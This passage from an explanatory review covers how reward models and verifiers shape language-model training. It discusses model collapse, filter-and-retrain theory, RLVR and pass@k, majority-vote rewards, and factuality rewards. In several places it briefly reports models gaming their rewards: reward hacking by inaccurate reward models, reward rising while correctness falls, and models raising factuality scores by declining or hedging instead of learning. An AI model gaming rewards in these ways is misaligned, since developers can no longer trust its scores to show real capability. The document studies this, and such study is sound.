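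The evidence best supports testing a reward model on the policy it will train. Reward variance is easy to include because measuring it takes only a sample of the policy's responses and their scores, with no human labels. Developers should put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances, since doubling every score would quadruple the variance. The result matters most for methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation, and it does not show whether the high-scoring responses are good.

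It is less certain that accuracy also has to be measured on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues compared test sets of responses written by four models. Accuracy on the policy's own responses was the best predictor for PPO (rank correlation 0.65, against 0.53 to 0.60 for the others) but the worst for best-of-n (0.64, against 0.68 to 0.70). The reward models' training data may explain the disagreement. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on responses from different sources, while Wen and colleagues only flipped labels, which should cause similar errors whoever wrote the response.

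The quality of the test responses also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on pairs of a top response and a middling one best predicted the results of PPO, which pushes the policy towards very high scores. Accuracy on pairs of a middling response and a poor one was more useful for predicting the results of best-of-n. A developer who plans to optimise a policy heavily against a reward model should therefore check that the reward model can tell excellent responses from decent ones.

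Rationale consistency helps identify judges that rely on superficial cues, but measuring it requires experts to write down their reasons, and its separate effect on policies remains unproven.

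## Can a verifier put outside knowledge into a model?

*Model collapse* is the decline in quality and variety that can happen when developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs. Each round adds more sampling errors, and rare kinds of output tend to disappear because few of them reach the next training set.

Filter-and-retrain also trains a model on its own outputs, but a verifier removes some of them first. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes how closed-loop self-training fails, while generating answers and checking them with an outside procedure, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can succeed. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a simple statistical model to explain why in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The verifier's choices carry both its knowledge and its errors into the retrained model.

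### A model that estimates numbers

Yi and colleagues study linear regression, in which an outcome *y* depends on a list of inputs *x* through a list of unknown coefficients θ:

*y* = *x*ᵀθ + noise

The term *x*ᵀθ multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the results. The model starts with coefficients estimated from a limited number of real examples. In each round, it generates new outcomes from its current estimate plus fresh noise, and the verifier accepts some of them. The developer then fits a new estimate to only the accepted outcomes.

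The verifier accepts an example if

|*y* − *x*ᵀ*c*| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *s*

Here *c* is the verifier's *knowledge centre*, its own list of coefficients. An example passes if the gap between its outcome and the one *c* predicts is within the tolerance. The first part of the tolerance allows the coefficients to be off by a distance of up to *r* (‖*x*‖ is the length of the vector *x*), and *s* allows for noise. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between *c* and the true θ. Its *selectivity* depends on *r*, since a smaller *r* means more rejections. The model isn't given *c* or *r*, only which examples passed.

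Suppose a model has to estimate one number. The true value is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model's current estimate is 0. The verifier's centre is 1.2, and it accepts anything within 1.8 of that, from −0.6 to 3. The model generates numbers scattered around 0. The verifier rejects the 27% that fall below −0.6 and almost none at the top, so the accepted numbers average 0.45, and this average becomes the new estimate. The verifier's yes-or-no verdicts have moved the model towards 1.2 without revealing that number.

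### Why one round can help or hurt

An estimate from limited real data varies by chance with the sample. Filtering pulls estimates towards the verifier's centre, which reduces this variance but adds bias if the centre is not the true value. Retraining helps when the lower variance reduces the error by more than the bias increases it.

For one number, Yi and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error after a round, in units of the noise variance, is approximately

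*m*₂/*n*₁ + *m*₁² + (*m*₂² + *m*₁*m*₃)/*n*₀

where *n*₀ is the number of real examples and *n*₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. The other symbols describe the noise that would pass the filter if the model's estimate were exactly right: *m*₁ is its average, *m*₂ its variance and *m*₃ a measure of its lopsidedness. The variance *m*₂ is always below 1, because the filter removes extreme values. With an unbiased verifier, *m*₁ and *m*₃ are zero. Before retraining, the error is 1/*n*₀.

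The table applies the formula to verifiers that accept values within 1.8 of their centre, with 800 accepted examples.

| Real examples | Error before retraining | After, centre at 1.0 (unbiased) | After, centre at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0057 | 0.0094 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.0059 |

The biased verifier slightly improves the model that had 100 real examples but more than doubles the error of the model that had 400. A verifier that improves a weak model can therefore make a stronger one worse.

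More synthetic data shrinks only the first term, *m*₂/*n*₁, so it cannot remove all of the error. Even with an unbiased verifier and unlimited accepted examples, about half of the starting error would remain after one round, so further improvement takes more rounds.

### Why repeated rounds end at the knowledge centre

Near the centre, each round multiplies the estimate's remaining distance by *m*₂, which is about 0.7 for this verifier. From farther away, the estimate moves a little faster. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate anywhere, and sampling errors accumulate. With 100 examples a round, their combined variance would reach 1 after 100 rounds, as large as the noise in a single example. The verifier's pull towards the centre keeps that variance below about 0.014.

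Yi and colleagues prove a general version for *p* coefficients:

E‖θ̂ₖ − *c*‖² ≤ ρ^(2*k*) · E‖θ̂₀ − *c*‖² + *p*σ² · Σ ρ^(2(*k*−*j*)−1)/*nⱼ*

The sum runs over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. Here θ̂ₖ is the estimate after *k* rounds, σ² is the noise variance, *nⱼ* is the number of accepted examples per coefficient in each round, and ρ is a shrinkage factor below 1. The first term is what remains of the original distance, and it shrinks with every round. The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks only if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

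A stricter verifier would still bring the estimate to the centre, but faster. Accepting only values within 1 of the centre, instead of 1.8, would lower the factor from about 0.7 to 0.3. The verifier does have to reject errors in both directions, though. If it rejects only values that are too high, the estimate keeps falling without limit.

### Early gains and when to stop

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the distance to the centre shrinks by a factor of exactly 0.7 every round and sampling noise is negligible. The truth is still 1 and the model still starts at 0.

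| Round | Estimate, centre at 1.2 | Error, centre at 1.2 | Error, centre at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

With the biased verifier, the error falls from 1 to about 0.002 at round five, as the estimate passes the truth on its way to the centre, and then rises towards 0.2. The biased verifier gives better results than the unbiased one for the first six rounds, so a developer who compared them over five rounds would choose the wrong one for a longer run. Early gains are evidence that the centre lies in the right direction from the starting point, but they provide little evidence of how close it is to the truth.

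Stopping at round five would give an almost perfect estimate, but the developer needs a separate measure of quality to know when to stop. The acceptance rate can't serve as that measure because it keeps rising after the error has begun to grow. It is 72% at the start, 92% when the estimate equals the truth, and 93% at the centre.

There may also be no best moment to stop. If the centre were 0.8, the estimate would approach it from below, so the error would fall steadily and level off at 0.2. With many coefficients, some estimates may pass the truth while others stop short of it.

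### Simulations, digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated regression data, which tests the mathematics more than it provides evidence about language models. With 100 real and 800 synthetic examples, one round reduced the error when the verifier's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large, much as the formula predicts. Over 60 rounds with a bias of 1, the estimate settled at the verifier's centre instead of the truth, and did so sooner when the verifier was more selective.

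The second experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained an image generator on only 500 real images. The verifier was a second network, trained with up to 60,000 real images to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the researchers kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic and retrained the generator on those.

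After 40 rounds, the best generator had a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. This score measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Quality collapsed without filtering, and it levelled off early or declined with verifiers trained on fewer real images.

This is good evidence that a verifier can transfer knowledge, because the generator had seen only 500 real images. But the verifier's knowledge came from 60,000 images that the researchers already had, and training the generator on them directly worked better. When the generator also started with all 60,000, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement, as one would expect if the verifier had no further information to provide.

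In a related set of runs, Yi and colleagues also measured the generator's loss on real images it had not been trained on. This loss fell until about rounds 10 to 15, then rose to about 111 by round 50, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The inception distance, however, kept improving in the later rounds. The researchers attribute the difference to the verifier's bias, since it rewarded realistic-looking digits and tended to reject the kinds that were harder to generate.

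In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on 12.5% of XSUM, a collection of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the articles in the training set, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the true ones. On test articles, the model's score on the same measure rose in the early rounds and then stabilised. Without filtering, the score stayed near its starting value.

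The verifier in this experiment compared each summary with the true reference, so it had no bias by the researchers' measure of success. The experiment shows that a language model can benefit from filtering over several rounds. It doesn't test the more worrying prediction that the model will drift towards the centre of a biased verifier.

### What the regression model leaves out

The theorem assumes a single true set of coefficients. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model, in which case "distance from the truth" has no obvious meaning.

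The proof also assumes, for convenience, that inputs point along fixed, perpendicular directions and that each direction gets the same number of accepted examples. The researchers compare these directions to separate topics such as politics and sport. In practice, a verifier may accept many more answers on some topics than on others. Simulations with random inputs gave similar results, but they used a regression with one true answer.

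*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses random inputs directly. Its verifier has no bias and accepts any answer within a threshold δ of the correct value. Stricter filtering still does not always help, partly because it leaves fewer examples to learn from.

The verifier's effect also depends on how random the model's answers are. If the model added no noise, every accepted answer would equal its current prediction, and a new model fitted to those answers would reproduce the old one. If the noise is small compared with the model's error, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already handles well. More noise gives the verifier better answers to choose from, but too much adds errors and leaves few acceptable answers.

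When the noise is larger than both the threshold δ and the model's original error, and the developer retrains every coefficient, the error inherited from the old model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/noise)⁴. Halving the threshold cuts that error to about a sixteenth, as long as enough examples still pass. If the developer retrains only some of the coefficients, as many lightweight fine-tuning methods do, errors in the frozen ones remain, and the total error can fall and then rise as the filter gets stricter.

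### A sharp threshold for imperfect verifiers

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reached a more dramatic result for classification. In their theory, a generator labels examples as one of two classes, a verifier discards some of the labels, and a new model trains on the rest. As before, let *T* be the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether the generator's error rate is below

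*p*\* = 1 / (1 + *F*/*T*)

The new model is always right below this value and always wrong above it. Being below it means that more than half of the accepted labels are correct. Without a verifier, the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time before the new model fails. With a verifier that has *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.1, it can be wrong up to 90% of the time.

This result is much more optimistic than the 79% ceiling on sampling until acceptance, which assumed the same verifier and a model that is right 30% of the time. In this theory, training can do better because one simple rule has to fit all the examples, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Yi and colleagues object that the theory treats mistakes as noise added to the labels, while a real model's mistakes follow from what it has learned. In their regression, quality changes smoothly with the verifier's bias and selectivity.

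The change was also gradual in Feng and colleagues' own mathematics experiment. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a set of numbers that a standard program can compute exactly. When the transformer gave one answer, it was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it gave 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%, so the model could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it.

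They then trained new models from scratch on the generated answers. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers was still worse than the generator. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The new models began to beat the generator when *p*\* was about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every accurate answer and about 54% of the inaccurate ones. At that point, only about a third of the accepted answers were within 1%, well short of the majority the theorem requires. Many of the others may have been close enough to be useful, which the two-class theory doesn't account for.

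Feng and colleagues also tested imperfect verifiers on language, in a single round. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of news articles and summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and trained models on summaries selected in three ways. Selecting by similarity to the true summaries worked best. A model trained on the best eighth by this measure scored higher on word overlap than one trained on all the human-written summaries. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability also produced a better model than the generator. Selecting with a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, did no better than random selection.

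A stronger model is therefore not always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 was a poor judge here because its outputs were less correlated with Llama-2's. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that model verifiers accept more wrong answers when the answers resemble their own, which would make a verifier unlike the generator the better choice. These findings may conflict because Llama-3 only rated how probable each summary was, while the verifiers in the later study judged whether solutions were correct.

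Llama-2's self-selection succeeded without an outside verifier, so Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional articles and to the choice of which ones to train on. In Yi and colleagues' experiment with summaries, SmolLM2 also drew on a larger pool of articles than it had first trained on, and it wrote only its single most likely summary of each. In the regression model, retraining on answers without random variation would change nothing. Some of SmolLM2's gain may therefore have come from the choice of articles, and a comparison with self-selection would help to measure how much.

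### What happens to variety

In Yi and colleagues' regression, the model generates outcomes with the same amount of noise in every round, so its outputs can't become less varied. If the developer also re-estimated the amount of noise from the accepted examples, it would shrink, because filtering removes the extremes.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this loss of variety. In their theory, the model produces several candidates, and a person picks one, with a better chance for those that have a higher reward *r*. The next model trains on the picks. If the person chooses from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(*r*) and rescales, so after *t* rounds

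probability after *t* rounds ∝ starting probability × exp(*t* · *r*)

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with *β* = 1/*t*. So repeated filtering has the same effect as reinforcement learning with an ever weaker penalty, even though nobody gives the model a score.

Suppose a model writes in three styles, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its outputs and have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.6. After 10 rounds, the shares are about 1%, 52% and 47%. After 50 rounds, the third style has 98%, although its reward is only slightly higher than the second's. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model always ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those it could already write, so outputs with a starting probability of zero never appear. The average reward improves faster when rewards vary more between outputs, and it stops improving as that variation disappears.

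The highest-reward outputs, like the knowledge centre, are desirable only if the scorer is right. Mixing in real data limits the damage from a wrong scorer. If half of the training data in every round is real, no kind of output can fall below half of its share in the real data, but the model also stops short of the maximum reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), however, an image generator drifted when attackers influenced the selection, and adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that people's preferences also shift as they see more of the model's output, which would move the target.

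### Tests on larger language models

A direct test of the knowledge centre would involve giving a large language model a verifier with a known bias and tracking the model over many rounds. None of these studies does this, but two others are relevant to parts of the theory.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) used a reward model to filter a language model's solutions to mathematics problems. When the number of training examples stayed the same in each round, performance rose and then declined. When the number grew from round to round, performance was generally steadier, although it still fell in some very long runs. One would expect a biased verifier to cause this rise and fall, but repeated fine-tuning can also harm a model in other ways. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to show that the model was moving towards the reward model's particular errors.

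In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions the models had invented. A strong external model checked the answers. In one case, Llama-3-8B got better at some mathematical skills it was already good at, such as questions about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra and scheduling. The researchers estimated the model's skills from patterns of right and wrong answers.

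Checking answers does not ensure that the model practises the right questions. This problem does not arise in the regression theory, where every direction has the same number of accepted examples. Luo and colleagues tried to correct uneven practice by identifying skills the model lacked, generating questions about them, and keeping those on which the model was uncertain between several plausible answers. This raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary method of generating questions and 71.9% for human-written data. They trained each new model from the same base model on all the data gathered so far, including the original human data, which should make collapse less likely than in a chain where each model learns only from the previous one.

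## What limits the knowledge a verifier can add?

Filtering moves a retrained model towards the verifier's knowledge centre. In the regression that shows this, random noise could produce any number, including the right one. A language model chooses among distinct answers, and it may write the right one so rarely that the filter has almost no correct answers to keep.

Suppose a model is asked what year a small bridge opened, and the right answer is 1913. The meaning of "adding knowledge" then depends on what the model answers before training.

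| The model's answers before training | What a verifier would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1913 in 60% of samples, 1931 in 20% | Make a known answer more frequent |
| 1913 in 5%, 1931 in 70% | Correct a belief, by strengthening an answer the model holds weakly |
| 1913 in practically none | Supply a missing fact |

If the correct answer to a question is 1913 and the model already gives that answer most often, it can improve just by giving its most common answer more consistently. If only 5% of its answers are 1913, something outside the model has to favour 1913 over 1931. If the model never writes 1913, a verifier's verdicts cannot reinforce it.

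### The sampling limit

If a response is correct with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to describe what training can reach.

| Probability of the correct answer | 16 samples | 128 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
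| 0.001 | 1.6% | 12% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The KL-penalty formula only rescales the starting probabilities, so an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Wu and colleagues point out that language models never assign exactly zero, so every finite response is possible in principle. But an answer whose probability is far below 1/*n* will usually be missing from *n* samples.

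Training on other prompts can still raise that probability, since the same parameters produce every answer. This helps most when a solution has several steps. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem 59% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new reasoning paths in this way, from sub-tasks the model can already solve. Such training helps less with isolated facts, such as the year a particular bridge opened, because they usually can't be worked out from easier questions.

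### The information limit

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the outcome of a fair coin toss. If the verifier accepts a share *q* of responses, the average per verdict is at most

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

This is 1 bit when *q* is 0.5 but only 0.011 bits when *q* is 0.001, because nearly every verdict is then a predictable rejection. Choosing the best of *n* responses carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 3 bits for eight responses and 6 for 64. Errors lower these figures. If a verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random, each carries at most 0.53 bits.

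For example, if the bridge could have opened in any of 1,000 years, naming the year takes about 10 bits. Someone who could ask whether it opened before a given year would need about ten questions. A policy can only submit one year at a time, so it would need about 500 guesses on average. A sentence that states the year supplies all 10 bits at once.

The limit is on how much information the verdicts give the model, not on how much the model improves. A few bits can be enough to make a model switch to a better method it already knows, which could improve thousands of answers.

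### Does RLVR teach new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and then scored higher as *k* grew. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

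The base model could also solve nearly every problem from the 2024 AIME competition that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, although they checked only two problems.

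Wu and colleagues compared which questions models could solve before and after training, using up to 16,384 attempts on each question. After unusually long reinforcement learning, one model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the base model could. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model may solve a hard question in one set of samples and miss it in the next, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

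The training still raised single-attempt accuracy on a hard graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, though the original and trained models both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

Given enough attempts, a base model can overtake a trained model even if it has no ability the trained model could never learn. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model always solves one and never the other. The trained model's average success rate is 50% however many attempts it gets, while the base model's rises from 5% with one attempt to 99% with 100. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats such results as evidence that training moves probability of success between prompts, not as evidence of an absolute ceiling on ability.

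One objection is that base models sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a success only if a model judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outperformed its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every *k* up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

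The objection depends on the judge, which would make the gap look too large if it rejected more of the base model's valid but untidy solutions. Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that each model rarely solved. They found valid reasoning for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. This gives no sign that the base model guessed more, but the sample is very small.

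In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence for new abilities. They turned a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it on 742 puzzles and tested it on 100 others.

When the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the model learned nothing. Rewarding the share of tests passed got training started, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

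This result is consistent with the sampling limit. The graded reward could give credit to partly working programs, which the model did write, and it carried more information than a pass or fail. With ten tests, a score has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. The later stage also produced 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps, which gave the model far more chances to find a complete solution than the 128 attempts in the original test. Still, the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly perfect scores on unseen puzzles, so in practical terms it gained an ability.

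The choice of training problems also matters. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR made some initially unsolvable problems solvable, even though pass@256 can fall overall. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. The declines in other studies may therefore come partly from continued training on problems the model could already solve.

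New combinations of skills are easier to learn than new strategies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target also solved versions with more numbers and with structures absent from training. But in *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, training on separate skills often didn't help models solve problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

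Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If the base model writes a solution once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher with enough computing power can find it and call it "already there", but a user will probably never see it. The evidence favours the view that RLVR with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Graded rewards and a focus on hard problems can extend what a model can do. These gains are mostly in procedures, which a model can build from smaller steps, so they are weak evidence about whether a verifier can add isolated facts.

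### Rewards the model generates itself

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no outside source of correct answers. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the policy earns a reward for each response that matches it. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues (2025) used this method to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 12.9 to 40.2. Some of that gain is doubtful, because the model may have seen those problems before.

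At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers often differ from one another and even a wrong label rejects most of them. For example, if two of 20 responses share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 17 all give different wrong answers, the shared answer becomes the label. The 17 are correctly rejected, so 85% of the rewards are correct. These rewards would still push the model toward the wrong answer on this question, because they favor the two responses that share it and reject the only correct one.

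A majority vote can make a known answer more frequent, but when the most common answer is wrong, it reinforces the mistake. Each update also makes the majority larger. A policy that gave the same wrong answer every time would always earn the full reward.

This feedback can lead to collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that He and colleagues (2026) tested rewards of this kind on full-sized training sets. All of the rewards sharpened the model's initial preferences and eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Training on small sets, or on the test questions themselves, was more likely to help.

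Average accuracy can hide a model's loss of the ability to solve some problems. Across three models that Lin and colleagues (2026) studied, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added the ability to solve only 0.7%, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

### How a little outside checking helps

In JURY-RL, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the majority answer only if a Lean proof supports it. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training with an answer key for three models. For one of them, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56. About 15% of the answers the proof system accepted were wrong. A check like this can stop training from reinforcing a wrong majority answer, but it does not find a correct minority answer because it tests only the majority one.

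Liao and colleagues (2026) instead used a tool-based verifier to give some responses more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the responses the verifier accepted were correct, but the weighted vote beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

An invented example shows how such a weak verifier can help. Suppose 16 responses include four correct ones, five that share a wrong answer, and seven with different wrong answers. The verifier accepts three of the correct responses, one of those that share a wrong answer, and five of the remaining seven, so only a third of the accepted responses are correct. If an accepted response counts as three votes and a rejected one as one, the correct answer gets ten votes, the common wrong answer seven, and every other answer at most three. The verifier's mistakes do little harm because they are spread over many answers.

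Discarding every rejected response made results worse in Liao and colleagues' experiments, probably because the verifier sometimes rejects all the correct responses to a question. A filter then removes the right answer completely, while a weighted vote only gives it less weight.

A developer can also pay for correct labels on a few questions. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by L. Wang and colleagues (2026), labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random. A label changes the reward only where the majority answer is wrong. If the majority is wrong on 26% of questions, as Liao and colleagues found on MATH-500, labelling a random 20% of questions would correct the reward on about 5% of the full set. Labelling only questions where the majority is wrong would correct it on 20%.

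### Verifiers that use search

A verifier can look up facts that the policy hasn't learned. If only the verifier has access to the source, the policy still receives just a score, and both limits apply. If the retrieved text is also added to the policy's prompt, it can make an unlikely answer likely, and the verifier can then score that answer highly.

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, reward an agent that searches for information over several turns. The method needs no answer key. It measures whether retrieved text supports an answer, which is not the same as whether the answer is true:

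1. The agent attempts each question several times, searching and reading before it answers.
2. A separate language model groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The same model scores how strongly the retrieved passages support each group's answer.
4. Each group's weight is its share of the attempts multiplied by exp(*η* × support), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The number *η* sets how much the evidence counts.
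5. An attempt earns its group's weight for the final answer. Each turn also earns a reward if it made that answer more probable.

Suppose five of eight attempts answer 1931 with a support score of 0.2, and three answer 1913 with a score of 0.8. With *η* = 1, the weights are 0.48 for 1931 and 0.52 for 1913, so the evidence gives the minority answer more weight. The reward for a turn is the group's weight times the change in the answer's log probability. If one search raised the probability of 1913 from 10% to 40%, the reward for that turn would be 0.52 × log 4, or about 0.72, before the method combines and normalises the rewards.

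On seven search-based question-answering benchmarks, the method did better than other rewards that don't use an answer key and came close to the average result of training with one. Because it scores each answer against only the passages retrieved in the policy's own attempts, the policy might learn to search for text that agrees with a wrong answer. The agents could also search during the tests, so the results measure how well they find and use evidence, not what they remember.

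### Learning a fact or learning to decline

A *factuality reward* scores a response on whether its claims are true. In a simple version, the verifier splits the response into claims, looks each one up, and adds a point if the source supports it or subtracts one if the source contradicts it. Saying "I don't know" earns no points.

Suppose the policy gives 16 responses to the bridge question, of which one is correct, 13 are wrong and two decline to answer. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of +3.13, each refusal +1.34 and each wrong response −0.45. The update therefore favours both the correct answer and declining. In a group with no correct answer, only declining gets a positive advantage. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, about 98% of groups will not contain it.

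Declining also works on any question the policy can't answer, whereas the policy has to learn each fact separately. Hedging can have a similar effect, since "in the early twentieth century" is true but less informative than "1913". The factuality score may therefore rise without the model learning anything new, as in this invented test of 100 questions that the model answers without the source.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are correct |
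|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Learned only to decline | 40 | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| Learned 30 facts | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |

The model that learned no facts has the highest share of correct answers. Declining to answer is valuable because a wrong answer can do harm. But to tell whether the model learned facts, a developer has to remove the source and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

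### Supplying the text directly

If the source is available, a developer can put it in the prompt, which gives the model the fact immediately but only for that conversation. The developer can also train the model to predict the text. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the model assigns probability *p*. Prediction training raises that token's internal score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Plain reinforcement learning with a perfect verifier raises it on average in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), because the model has to write the answer before the verifier can reward it. When *p* is 0.001, prediction training raises the score 1,000 times as much as reinforcement learning does on average.

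This fits two comparisons from the dispute over RLVR. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised pass@k well above the base model's at every *k*. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics collection in two ways, by imitating solutions and by reinforcement learning. Imitation preserved or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

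Some methods combine the two approaches. VeriFree, which Gupta and Joshi describe, lets the policy reason, then rewards it according to the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. A line of reasoning that raises that probability from 0.1% to 0.3% earns a higher reward, even though the policy never wrote the answer.

Someone must already have a text to supply it to a model, but a proof checker can reward a correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, if the policy writes one.

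## How can a verifier be tested before it is used?

To test a verifier, a developer runs it on responses already labeled correct or incorrect and counts the disagreements. The count is useful only if the responses resemble those the verifier will judge and the labels are more reliable than the verifier's verdicts. A developer can also look up a reward model's score on a public benchmark. Scores on the best benchmarks are fairly good predictors of how well a reward model will choose among several responses, but poor predictors of how well it will work in training.

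### Building a test set

The developer first has to decide what counts as correct, which can be difficult even for simple requests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints to users' questions, such as answering without the letter "u". A dull answer may obey the constraint while a much better one breaks it, and it isn't obvious which deserves the higher score. The benchmark avoids this problem by taking all the answers to a question from the same model, to keep their quality similar. A developer who trains a policy can't avoid it, because the policy may write both kinds of answer. Asking people to choose doesn't fully settle the question either, because they sometimes pick a response that only appears to match what they want, as Gao and colleagues point out.

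A verifier should be tested on responses from the policy it will steer, generated with the same kinds of prompt and the same sampling settings. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that worked without reference answers. Its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. A developer who had tested that judge on a weak model's answers would have greatly overestimated its ability to catch a stronger model's errors.

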